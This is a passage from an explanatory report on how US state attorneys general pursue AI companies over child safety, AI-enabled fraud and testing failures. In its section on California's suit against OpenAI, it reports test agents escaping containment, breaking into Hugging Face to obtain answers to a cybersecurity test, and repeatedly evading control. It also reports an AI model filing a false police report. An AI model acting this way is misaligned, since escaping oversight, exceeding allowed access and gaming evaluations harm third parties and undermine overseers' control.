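OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. On 29 October Character Technologies announced that it would end open-ended chats, its app's main feature, for users under 18 from late November. Legal Reader quotes the company's claim that this went "much further than the law requires". Both companies acted within about two months of the August letter and before the December one.

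The letters may have helped, but lawsuits and the publicity around them also gave the companies reason to act, and the effects cannot be separated. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI on 26 August, and families had already sued Character Technologies.

The changes were also incomplete, according to the states that sued. Florida says OpenAI's parental controls work only if a family chooses to link accounts, and that even then parents receive alerts only in limited situations. Kentucky says children could still reach Character.AI's open-ended chats by entering a false birth date. No court order required either change, so either company could have reversed its change without breaking a promise to a state.

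AGs can use the same power to demand information for purposes that have little to do with protecting consumers. In mid-2025 Missouri's AG asked for documents on the training and design of a chatbot that had ranked President Trump unfavourably on antisemitism (*State AGs and Mark Twain Hold Companies Accountable for AI Use*, 2025).

### Counting the cases

Headlines about a surge in state enforcement against AI often rely on broad counts. The most detailed count comes from Troutman Pepper Locke, a firm that defends companies against AGs. Its *Privacy, Security and AI Enforcement Report* (2026) recorded 31 actions in 2022, 65 in 2024, 99 in 2025 and 43 in the first four months of 2026.

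The firm classed only 36 of the 307 actions it has recorded since 2020 as AI, compared with 203 as privacy and 68 as cybersecurity. It recorded 9 AI actions in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 12 in the first four months of 2026. These counts include actions by dedicated privacy regulators, such as California's, as well as by AGs.

The firm also defines "action" loosely, counting published guidance and statements of priorities as well as lawsuits, settlements and demands for documents. Of the 12 AI entries for 2026, seven are guidance or something similar and one is the March letter to Congress, which leaves four of other kinds. The three largest coalitions the firm has recorded, of 57, 42 and 36 states and territories, all concern AI and all date from those four months. The coalition of 42 consists of the letter's signatories, so a large coalition does not always mean a large case.

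The firm found that 63 of 259 investigations and formal actions, about a quarter, had led to a payment. It suggests that most of the others closed without one, but it does not record when cases end, so some may still be open. Twelve payments of $40 million or more make up 96% of the money, and the median of the rest is $530,000. Earnest's $2.5 million payment is well above that median but close to the $3 million median for finance and insurance companies.

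The firm's count stops in April 2026, before Florida and the eight states sued OpenAI. Those nine suits are more than twice the four formal AI actions from January to April, and OpenAI is far larger than Pieces or Earnest. Serious litigation has increased, but more recently than the firm's totals suggest.

### Where New York stands

New York led 26 of the 307 actions, second to California's 32. The firm does not say how many of the 26 involved AI, but there may be few, since two-thirds of all the entries concern privacy.

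The New York AG's office made regulation by prosecutor famous, but it has so far left the largest AI cases to other states. New York is not among the ten states whose AGs sued Character Technologies or OpenAI over harm to users, and Letitia James does not appear to have brought a comparable case against another chatbot maker. She has the legal authority to bring one. Since November 2025 she has been able to enforce a state law that requires operators of companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are not talking to a person. Since February 2026 she has also been able to sue over unfair and abusive practices under section 349.

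## Can they stop fraud committed with AI?

In the suits against OpenAI and Character Technologies, the state accuses the company that made the product. When a criminal uses AI to commit fraud, the main wrongdoer is someone else, who may be abroad and hard to identify. An AG can rarely take that person to court, so stopping the fraud depends largely on action against the businesses the criminal used: the phone carrier, the payment service, the social media platform and the maker of the AI tool. The law generally makes these businesses liable only if they knew about the fraud or ignored clear signs of it. AGs have good ways to prove this against a phone carrier, but they do not appear to have tried to prove it against the developer of a general AI model that helped a scammer.

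### How much fraud involves AI?

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received just over a million complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. It counted complaints involving AI separately for the first time. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, and those victims lost $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. The table compares PPC Land's AI figures with IC3's overall loss figures.

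| Type of fraud | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email compromise (posing as a boss or supplier to obtain a payment) | $3 billion | $30 million | 1% |
| Tech support | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 1% |
| Romance and confidence | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |
| Employment | $363 million | Almost $13 million | 4% |

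Scams that clone the voice of a relative in trouble get a lot of attention, but they account for only a little over $5 million in reported losses. That figure is probably much too low. IC3 labels a complaint as AI only if the victim mentions it, so the more convincing the fake, the less likely it is to be counted. Some complaints may also be wrongly labeled as AI, because a victim of a bogus "AI trading" scheme might mention AI even if the scammer never used any.

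The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to Congress, puts reported fraud losses for 2025 at $15.9 billion, with no separate figure for AI. This total overlaps with that of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which passes complaints to the FTC's database. Most victims never report, and the FTC estimates that the true cost of fraud in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion. Attorneys general therefore have no reliable baseline for judging whether enforcement is reducing AI fraud.

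### The New Hampshire robocalls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters began receiving recorded calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged Democrats to "save your vote for the November election". The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party. Nobody lost money, but scam calls use the same phone networks. Officials pursued almost everyone involved.

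New Hampshire's AG, John Formella, asked for help from the Industry Traceback Group, a body run by phone companies that traces illegal calls back from carrier to carrier. Sixteen days after the calls, his office's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024) named the source as Life Corporation and the carrier as Lingo Telecom, both Texas companies. Lingo had already cut off Life Corporation's service. Formella ordered Life Corporation to stop and subpoenaed both companies.

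The man behind the calls was Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans. He admitted paying a magician $150 to make the recording, and said he wanted to warn people about AI. Several cases followed:

- New Hampshire charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him of all of them in June 2025. Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden on all charges*, reports his defence that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, because the national party had not sanctioned it, and that the recording never used Biden's name.
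- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, fined Kramer $6 million for using false caller ID with intent to defraud and cause harm. It found that he had caused nearly 10,000 illegal calls.
- The League of Women Voters and three voters brought a civil suit. Kramer never responded, and in November 2025 a federal judge awarded each voter $7,500 and banned him from doing the same thing anywhere in the country.

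The acquittal did not block the civil suit. The *Report and Recommendation* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2025) explains that the voters sued under different statutes, with a lower standard of proof. The same reasoning would help an attorney general who sued after a failed prosecution.

The money may be hard to collect. Kramer told reporters that he would not pay the fine or the voters, according to Insurance Journal (2025). He was an American who had admitted what he did. A scammer abroad would have been much harder to find and would have had even less reason to pay.

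### Phone carriers

Lingo did pay, settling for $1 million and a compliance plan under the FCC's *Order* (2024). The FCC had first proposed a $2 million fine because Lingo gave the calls the highest rating for trustworthy caller ID without checking the number. CyberScoop quotes FCC commissioner Nathan Simington as saying that Lingo "probably complied with industry standards", since the FCC had never specified how carriers should make these checks. Companies also complain that in regulation by prosecutor the enforcer sets the standard after the event.

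AGs can use a clearer rule against carriers, the federal Telemarketing Sales Rule, which states can also enforce. It forbids a company from giving "substantial assistance" to a telemarketer when the company "knows or consciously avoids knowing" that the telemarketer is breaking the rule. The AG has to prove that the telemarketer's calls were illegal, that the carrier gave real help, and that it knew or chose not to find out.

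Warning letters, like those the AGs sent to chatbot makers, help with the last of these. In April 2025 the Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force (2025), a group of 51 AGs, told Lingo that the Industry Traceback Group had sent it at least 630 notices about suspicious calls since 2019, more than 105 of them after the AGs' own warning in November 2023. The task force estimated that Lingo had carried 148.6 million calls from people posing as the Social Security Administration or the tax authorities between January 2020 and June 2022.

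The task force first demanded documents from Lingo in August 2022, and almost three years later it was still sending letters. It has sued other carriers, including Avid Telecom, which the AGs accused of making more than 7.5 billion calls to people on the national Do Not Call Registry (Insurance Journal, 2023).

In August 2025 the task force warned 37 smaller carriers. It then wrote to four large ones, Inteliquent, Bandwidth, Lumen and Peerless. The Illinois Attorney General's Office accuses these four of routing suspected illegal calls despite years of warnings. In July 2026, 49 AGs asked the FCC to tighten the rules that let scammers obtain real phone numbers, according to NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 49 Attorneys General Urges Federal Action on Illegal Robocalls* (2026). An FCC rule would bind every carrier at once, without the AGs having to prove what each one knew.

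### Payment services and platforms

The FTC says it gives top priority to pursuing American companies that help foreign fraudsters, because cases abroad are slow and expensive. In 2025 it reached a $5 million settlement with Paddle, a British payment processor with an American subsidiary. The FTC alleged that Paddle had collected card payments for tech-support scammers in Cyprus without crucial safeguards.

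When an AG pursues a payment company, the company's liability often depends on who made the transfer. The federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act generally requires a bank to refund a transfer that the customer did not authorise, such as one made by a thief with a stolen password. Most cloned-voice scams trick the customer into sending the money herself, for example by convincing her that her grandson is in jail, and the Act gives her much less help.

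New York's two main cases show the difference. In January 2024 Letitia James sued Citibank, alleging that it failed to protect or repay customers after scammers got into their accounts. A year later, a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue. In August 2025 she sued Early Warning Services, which runs the Zelle payment network and is owned by a group of large banks. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped a similar suit that March. James alleges that the company designed Zelle without basic safeguards, and that scammers stole more than $1 billion from its users between 2017 and 2023. The Zelle suit would be the more useful precedent for cloned-voice scams, because its claims concern the network's design and so cover customers who were tricked into paying.

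Cryptocurrency kiosks, which let people turn cash into digital currency, are another target. PPC Land reports that IC3 recorded $389 million in kiosk losses in 2025, 58% more than the year before. In May 2026, Missouri's AG sued a kiosk operator under the state's consumer protection statute (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). That month seven AGs also settled with WeChat, a Chinese-owned messaging and payment service, over the laundering of drug money. WeChat agreed to use AI to detect such laundering, and an AG could ask for the same term in a scam case.

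Social media platforms carry some of the costliest scams. The FTC described the growth in *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher than in 2020* (2026) and testified that the losses exceeded $2 billion in 2025. Reuters reported that Meta had internally projected that scam advertising could account for up to 10% of its 2024 revenue. In December 2025 the AG of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta, alleging that it knowingly profited from these advertisements. Such a projection would be strong evidence of knowledge, which is usually the hardest thing to prove against an intermediary.

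### Sellers of cloning and fake-image tools

A company that never speaks to the victim can still be liable for supplying the means of deception. The FTC has long applied this theory, which lawyers call "means and instrumentalities", to businesses that give others false labels or sales scripts to use on consumers. The theory is harder to apply to software that also has honest uses.

In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, a small company with an AI writing tool, of supplying the means to produce fake customer reviews. The tool could turn a few words into a detailed review containing claims the user had never made. Andrew Ferguson, then a dissenting commissioner and later the FTC's chairman, objected that the tool was not deceptive in itself and that the FTC was punishing a company for what its customers might do. Rytr accepted an order to stop offering the feature, but the FTC cancelled it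 in December 2025. AGs can still bring such cases under state law, though defendants will cite the FTC's reversal.

In February 2024, Formella's office knew of press reports that the Biden recording was made with software from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, but could not confirm them. ElevenLabs was not a defendant in any of the cases that followed. To hold such a company liable, an AG would probably need evidence that it knew about this kind of misuse, or had good reason to expect it, and did too little to prevent it. It would help to show that the company ignored complaints or let customers copy a stranger's voice without any check on consent.

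Sites that make fake nude images are an easier target because the harmful image is the product. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 such sites. His claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which some city attorneys can enforce as well as the AG, relied on state and federal laws against making or sharing intimate images without consent. He did not have to connect a general-purpose tool to a crime someone else later committed.

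Several of the operators were abroad. By mid-2025, Chiu's office said, ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California, and one American operator had agreed to pay $100,000 and stop. New sites can open under new names, so these gains may not last.

### Developers of general models

An AG could argue that a developer acted unfairly by releasing a model without reasonable safeguards against fraud. DLA Piper's *The State AG Dispatch* (2026) reports that the AGs of California and Connecticut are investigating image-generation models for allegedly enabling fake intimate images on a large scale. Florida's suit against OpenAI also tries to hold a developer responsible for what criminals did with its product, but it concerns violence rather than scams.

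Fraud would be harder to prove. A nude image of a real person is often suspicious on its face, but a scam email may look like any other request for payment. The developer can therefore say it had no way to recognise the crime. The AG would also have to show that the model made a difference, even though the scammer could have used a competitor's model or an open one running on his own computer. The best evidence would be internal records showing that the developer had identified a group of scammers and left their accounts open.

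### One scam across three states

Suppose a woman in Ohio gets a call in what sounds like her grandson's voice. The caller says he has been arrested and needs $9,000 for bail. He actually works in a call centre abroad and cloned the voice from a video the grandson posted online.

| Step | Who is involved | Can an AG reach them? |
|---|---|---|
| The caller chooses a victim and plays the voice | A call centre abroad | Rarely, without help from foreign police |
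| Software clones the voice | A company in New York | Yes, for records; it is liable only if the AG can show it knew or should have known |
| The call enters the American network | A carrier in Texas | Yes, and the case is strong if the carrier ignored earlier notices |
| The woman sends the money | Her bank in Ohio | Yes, but the bank may owe her nothing, because she authorised the payment |
| Someone withdraws the cash and sends it on as cryptocurrency | A recruited account holder in Texas | Yes, but usually after the money has gone |

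Ohio's AG represents the victim, but the carrier and the cloning company are elsewhere and could dispute an Ohio court's authority over them. Foreign companies can do the same. TCL, a Chinese television maker and DLA Piper client, got a Texas privacy suit dismissed on that ground. Texas's AG is closer to the carrier but has no Texan victim. A $9,000 loss would not justify a cross-border investigation by either office, though the robocall task force can combine the victim's complaint with thousands of calls through the same carrier.

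None of this is likely to get her money back. The FTC notes that many countries restrict evidence-gathering before a lawsuit begins, and many refuse to enforce civil penalties. Calling her bank and the FBI quickly gives her a better chance. PPC Land reports that in 2025 an FBI team working with banks froze 58% of the $1.16 billion in transfers it tried to stop. Federal agents also have more success abroad. In December 2025 the FBI and India's Central Bureau of Investigation broke up a criminal network based in Noida, near Delhi, and arrested six people.

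### Investment fraud that trades on AI

Investment fraud accounts for about 70% of the losses that IC3 links to AI. Some of this is an old kind of fraud, in which a business lies to investors about what its product can do. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate. They alleged that he raised more than $40 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases, when contractors in the Philippines did most of the work by hand.

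New York's attorney general could bring such a case under the Martin Act without much technical expertise, because payroll records and messages to investors can show that the claim was false. The FTC has similarly used ordinary deception law against companies that promised customers easy money from AI products. In August 2025 it sued Air AI, which sold its services to small businesses, over claims about earnings and refunds.

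Other schemes have no real business behind them. In April 2023 California's financial regulator ordered Maxpread Technologies, which claimed to trade cryptocurrency with AI, to stop selling its investments. The chief executive in its promotional video was a computer-generated avatar reading a script. State regulators can act quickly against a promoter like this because it has to advertise publicly to find investors, but an order does little if the people running the scheme are abroad.

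The FBI attributes much cryptocurrency investment fraud to organised criminals in Southeast Asia, who hold trafficking victims in compounds and force them to run the scams. The bureau's most effective response has been to warn the people who are paying the scammers. In 2025 its agents contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78% of whom did not know that they were being scammed, and the bureau estimates that this saved them $226 million. AGs receive complaints about the same schemes and could warn victims in a similar way without having to identify a defendant.

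## What happens when an AI developer will not settle?

When a developer refuses to settle, an AG has to sue, and a case against a large technology company can take years. California's AG, Rob Bonta, negotiated safety and governance commitments from OpenAI in October 2025 and sued the company in November 2026. He had more bargaining power in 2025 because OpenAI needed him not to oppose a change to its corporate structure.

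### The 2025 commitments

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and later built its business in a subsidiary. In 2024 it planned to free that business from the nonprofit's control. California's AG supervises charitable assets in the state, and Delaware's AG represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

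Delaware's AG, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to advise her. After she and Bonta pressed OpenAI, it dropped its original plan and agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. Relations with Bonta were friendly at that stage. Insurance Journal reported that in September 2025 he was "encouraged" by a talk with Sam Altman about children's use of ChatGPT and thought the company was acting quickly.

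The California Attorney General and OpenAI signed their memorandum on 27 October 2025. OpenAI's main commitments were these:

- The nonprofit appoints the directors of the new public benefit corporation and can remove them.
- When those directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
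- The committee's chair cannot sit on the corporation's board, but can attend its meetings and see the same information.
- Senior executives must be available to meet the AG's office every quarter.
- The nonprofit gives the AG 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the corporation's mission or a move of either headquarters out of California.

Jennings announced a Statement of No Objection the next day, with most of the same commitments. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* notes that both AGs made their consent conditional on the commitments and kept the right to go to court.

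Few settlements give a safety committee this much power over a company's products, but Bonta would find the terms hard to enforce. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, but the memorandum sets no penalty for a breach and provides for no independent auditor. Unlike a New York assurance, it does not make a breach evidence of lawbreaking. Its safety terms mostly specify who makes decisions and place few limits on what they can decide. If the committee had reviewed and approved a dangerous testing method, OpenAI would still have kept its promise.

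Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) also questioned how far the two boards would overlap. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), produced by campaigners, found that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sat on the corporation's board. OpenAI had met the memorandum's requirement to add one more director who served only the nonprofit, appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline. The campaigners also doubt that the safety committee has enough staff, but the memorandum sets no staffing level that a court could apply.

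### From the Hugging Face attack to a subpoena

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing experimental models when AI agents running on them got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had reached five customer datasets. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

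AGs had not dealt with this kind of harm before. The models were not on sale and the victim was another company, so the AGs had to apply consumer law to a developer's private research.

Fifteen attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, wrote to OpenAI's Sam Altman. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported the letter on 4 August and quotes its warning that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law". According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they told the company to keep every relevant record, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the testing until it could show that the testing was safe.

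The demand to keep records has the most legal weight, because a judge can punish a company that destroys evidence after such a warning. The AGs could not order OpenAI to stop testing without going to court. The company announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September, but it ended on 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

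Florida, one of the fifteen, had already sued OpenAI in June, and five others sued in October: Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana and Nebraska. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the October suits cite the Hugging Face attack as well as harm to ChatGPT's users, and that Iowa's includes a separate count over the testing of agents.

California did not sign the letter and ran its own inquiry. Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on the 30th. His office was also watching whether the rest of the AI industry complied with state law, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

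### California's suit

California Attorney General Bonta sued on 16 November, 47 days after that subpoena. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the nonprofit and the public benefit corporation as defendants and makes two claims.

**Unfair competition.** Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. He also objects to the testing itself, in which OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards that its public models have. According to Headwaters Wire, he alleges that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring that its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, called for.

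**Public nuisance.** A court can order whoever caused a public nuisance to remove it, which can be expensive. Ten Californian cities and counties brought a public nuisance claim against makers of lead paint, and three of the makers agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. It is less clear what a court would order an AI developer to do, since the danger comes from future experiments.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the AG's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports. That gap could support the claim that OpenAI misled people, although the two totals may be based on different definitions of an incident.

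Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to the complaint, as quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the company handed over "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI must have provided something more useful, since the company itself admitted to 80 incidents. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that OpenAI had engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

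An AG whose subpoena goes unanswered can ask a judge to order compliance. By suing, Bonta gained a litigant's right to demand documents and question witnesses under oath. But he had to set out his case before he had seen much of the evidence, and he makes his allegations on "information and belief". Spitzer, by contrast, had Merrill Lynch's internal emails before he went public.

The suit does not appear to rely on the 2025 commitments. The complaint cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not the charity law that gave Bonta a say over the restructuring. The memorandum left him free to sue, because it does not affect other litigation and he reserved all his rights.

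The memorandum would also have been a poor basis for this case. The safety committee can halt a release, but these models escaped before release. The committee also oversees "model development", but the memorandum gives it authority to act without a specific duty to inspect the testing. Bonta would have had to show that the committee's failure to act broke a promise.

### The case against settling alone

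Pusateri complained that the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). OpenAI had already asked for industry-wide policies from the eight states that sued in October.

OpenAI is right that the problem is wider. Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes OpenAI agents getting into an Australian government health database and an Anthropic model sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. Matthew Platkin, a former New Jersey attorney general, is one of the nonprofits' lawyers. If the nonprofits win, a court could order all five companies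 to change their testing. But only public officials can collect civil penalties under that law, so the companies have less to fear from the nonprofits than from Bonta.

A developer has another reason to avoid being the first to sign. If OpenAI alone had to test more slowly, another company could release a comparable model first. The clause on rivals in Meta's settlement is meant to reduce this problem.

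Settling with one state also leaves the other cases open. Bernard and Hendrix count nine state courts that will consider many of the same claims against OpenAI, not including Bonta's. The eight states that sued in October share the same lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical, which keeps the cost low for each state. If OpenAI settled with Arizona, the other states would probably treat Arizona's terms as a minimum. People who say ChatGPT harmed them or their relatives have also brought more than a dozen private suits, and a settlement with a state would not end those.

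These are good reasons to prefer a common rule, but a company can still accept safeguards while it waits for one. *OpenAI Report Card* says OpenAI asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to strengthen the state's AI safety law with shutdown controls and independent audits. OpenAI could offer Bonta both in a settlement. Barmann notes that a comprehensive AI bill is stuck in Congress even though OpenAI and Anthropic support it. Until Congress acts, a developer that holds out for a national rule can keep testing under the current rules. A developer can also go to court first, as Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, did when it sued California over a state AI law.

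### When is it cheaper to settle?

Leaving principle aside, a company should settle when

payment + cost of conduct terms < (chance of losing × loss at trial) + legal costs + reputational costs.

The left side is the cost of settling and the right side is the expected cost of refusing. Legal costs include only money the company has yet to spend, and reputational costs include only damage that a settlement would avoid.

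The loss at trial is the hardest part to estimate, because it depends on what a court counts as a violation. Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the most OpenAI could owe in penalties would be $400,000. Headwaters Wire reports that the complaint attributes about 17,600 separate actions to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If each of those were a violation, the maximum would be $88 million. If the court counted each person who read a misleading promise about safety, and 5 million Californians had read it (a number made up for illustration), the maximum would be $25 billion.

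A simpler example shows how the number of violations counted affects the decision to settle. Every number is invented except the two penalty rates, California's $2,500 and the $10,000 that Florida can seek for a wilful violation. A developer, with a single company as defendant, receives the same offer from each state. Settling would cost it $80 million, made up of a $20 million payment and conduct terms that cost $60 million in staff and lost customers. A trial would cost $30 million in lawyers' fees and bad publicity, and the developer has a 25% chance of losing.

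| What the court counts | Violations | Expected cost of refusing at $2,500 each | Expected cost of refusing at $10,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each security incident | 80 | About $30 million | About $30 million |
| Each user who complained | 30,000 | $49 million | $105 million |
| Each user in the state | 1 million | $655 million | $2.5 billion |

The developer should refuse to settle whenever refusing would cost less than $80 million. Refusing and settling cost the same when the penalty after a loss would be $200 million, which takes 80,000 violations at California's rate or 20,000 at Florida's. The developer should fight both states if courts count incidents and settle with both if they count every user. If courts count complaints, it should fight California and settle with Florida, although its conduct was the same in each state.

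A real company would make at least two adjustments. It would expect to pay less if it refused to settle, because a judge can award much less than the maximum and an appeals court may cut a large award, as one did in New York's case against Donald Trump. It would also count the risk that a court imposes the conduct terms if the company loses. In the example, a 25% chance of that adds $15 million to the cost of refusing, so the developer should settle if it faces at least 56,000 violations in California or 14,000 in Florida.

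The first settlement is the most expensive. If the developer changes its product for the whole country, it spends the $60 million once, and a second settlement on the same terms costs it only the $20 million payment. The developer therefore has a reason to resist the first state and to prefer a single deal with all the states.

States also gain from acting together. Suppose ten states make the same offer and each court counts 30,000 violations at $2,500. Settling with one state would cost the developer more than fighting it. But settling with all ten would cost $260 million, while fighting them would cost $488 million if every trial were as expensive as the first. If the later trials cost almost nothing, because the lawyers reuse their work and the bad publicity has already happened, fighting would cost about $218 million and the developer should refuse to settle. Separate suits therefore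 put more pressure on OpenAI than their individual penalties suggest, provided that it has to pay for most of the work again in each state.

### A bank had more to lose

The same calculation explains why Merrill and Marsh settled quickly, since an accusation alone cost them more than the AG was asking for. OpenAI, though, has no licence to lose, and someone who uses ChatGPT for homework has less reason to leave over a security incident than an investor has to leave a broker who recommended bad shares.

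OpenAI's restructuring briefly gave Bonta and Jennings something like a regulator's power over a licence, because an objection from either AG could have delayed the deal or led to a lawsuit. They lost most of that power once the deal closed, and they never had it over Google, Meta or SpaceX, which were not nonprofits.

A sale of shares to the public may give states another opportunity to press for a settlement. OpenAI has been preparing for one, and a company planning such a sale has to tell investors about serious lawsuits and wants to settle them first. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that ten AGs have asked the SEC to look closely at Altman's other business interests before the sale. The AGs cannot block the sale themselves, but uncertainty about a $25 billion penalty could lower the price investors will pay.

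### When the company cannot pay

Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI and a defendant in the Kentucky and Pennsylvania suits, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. A very large penalty has little extra effect on a bankrupt company, because it cannot lose more than it has.

Bankruptcy normally freezes lawsuits so that creditors do not race each other for the company's assets. Federal law exempts governments enforcing laws that protect the public, so Kentucky can continue its case and ask for an injunction and a ruling on how much the company owes. To collect the money, it has to file a claim in the bankruptcy like other creditors, and in a liquidation ordinary debts generally come before penalties. Bankruptcy affects Pennsylvania's case less, because the state asked only for an order to stop.

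In early December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million. The bankruptcy court still has to approve the sale. Kentucky wants $2,000 per violation, so the bid would cover about 16,000 violations if the state were the only creditor. Kentucky also sued the two founders, and a company's bankruptcy does not usually protect its founders from their own liability.

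A judge can let the buyer take the platform free of the old company's debts. The buyer would still have to obey consumer protection law, but the states might have to start again to get any promise from it about how it will run the service.

A buyer of the platform would also get its users' conversations, some of them about sex or suicide. TechSpot reported in November that 42 AGs had objected to a sale of those chats. Bankruptcy law gives them an argument if the company's privacy policy promised not to pass on personal information. The judge must specifically approve a sale that breaks such a promise, usually after an independent ombudsman has examined the effect on privacy. In 2025, 27 states and the District of Columbia sued to stop 23andMe, a genetic testing company, from selling its customers' data in bankruptcy without their consent. The judge approved a sale to a nonprofit that was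 led by the company's co-founder and promised to keep the existing privacy policies.

Character Technologies says the buyer will receive its user data, except the accounts and data of people under 18. This exception protects only children the company knows are under 18. Kentucky alleges that other children entered false birth dates, and unless the company finds those accounts, the buyer will receive their conversations too.

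## How far does one state's power reach?

An AG can sue almost any company that regularly does business with people in the state, but a court there can usually punish only harm connected with that state. A settlement can reach further, because a company may agree to change its product everywhere. Neither a judgment nor a settlement stops another state from suing over the same conduct. Texas sued OpenAI in its own courts in October, as Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports. AGs from at least 11 states are suing the company, including Texas, California, Florida and the eight states that sued together.

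### When can a state sue an online company?

A court needs personal jurisdiction, meaning authority over the particular defendant. A company can always be sued in the states where it is incorporated and where it has its headquarters, so Delaware and California can easily sue OpenAI. Any other state has to show that the company deliberately sought business there and that the lawsuit arises from or relates to that business.

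The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ford Motor Company v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021) is the leading recent decision. A driver died in Montana and a passenger was injured in Minnesota, both in cars that Ford had originally sold in other states. Ford argued that nothing it did in either state had caused the crashes. All eight participating justices ruled against Ford because it advertised, sold and repaired the same models in both states. Crowell's *The Supreme Court Rejects "Causation-Only" Test for Specific Jurisdiction* quotes the central condition, that the company "serves a market for a product in a State" and the product injures a resident there.

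A chatbot developer with paying subscribers in a state fits that description well, although the justices said they were not deciding how the rule applies to internet transactions. The Florida Attorney General's Office follows the same reasoning in its complaint, alleging that ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, including thousands in the county where the state sued, and that OpenAI earns millions of dollars a year from Floridians. The state needs a separate argument for Sam Altman, who lives in California. It alleges that he personally directed the conduct that harmed Floridians, which will be harder to prove than the company's sales.

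In *Briskin v. Shopify, Inc.* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, dealt with the internet. Brandon Briskin, a Californian, bought something from an online shop that used Shopify, a Canadian company, to process payments. He alleged that Shopify put tracking software on his device and used the data to build a profile of him. Shopify replied that it treated Californians like everyone else and so had not aimed its conduct at California. A trial judge and three appeals judges agreed, but a larger panel of the court reversed them, holding that a company can aim its conduct at a state without singling that state out. About 30 states had backed Briskin, arguing that they needed to enforce their consumer laws against online businesses.

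Goldman (2025), in *Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law*, welcomes the court's refusal to write special rules for the internet but laments the result. Dechert (2025), a law firm, warns online companies that cookies and analytics tools may now expose them to suits in California. The decision doesn't bind courts in other regions. Even there, most AI developers would have a weaker defence than Shopify, because they deal directly with their users.

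### Foreign labs and downloadable models

A foreign lab whose app has many users in a state may fall under that state's jurisdiction by the same test as OpenAI and still be hard to sue effectively. The AG may have to deliver the lawsuit through the authorities of the lab's home country. If the lab ignores the suit, the AG can win by default and then find no assets in the United States to collect. The lab has a reason to cooperate only if it wants to keep its American customers.

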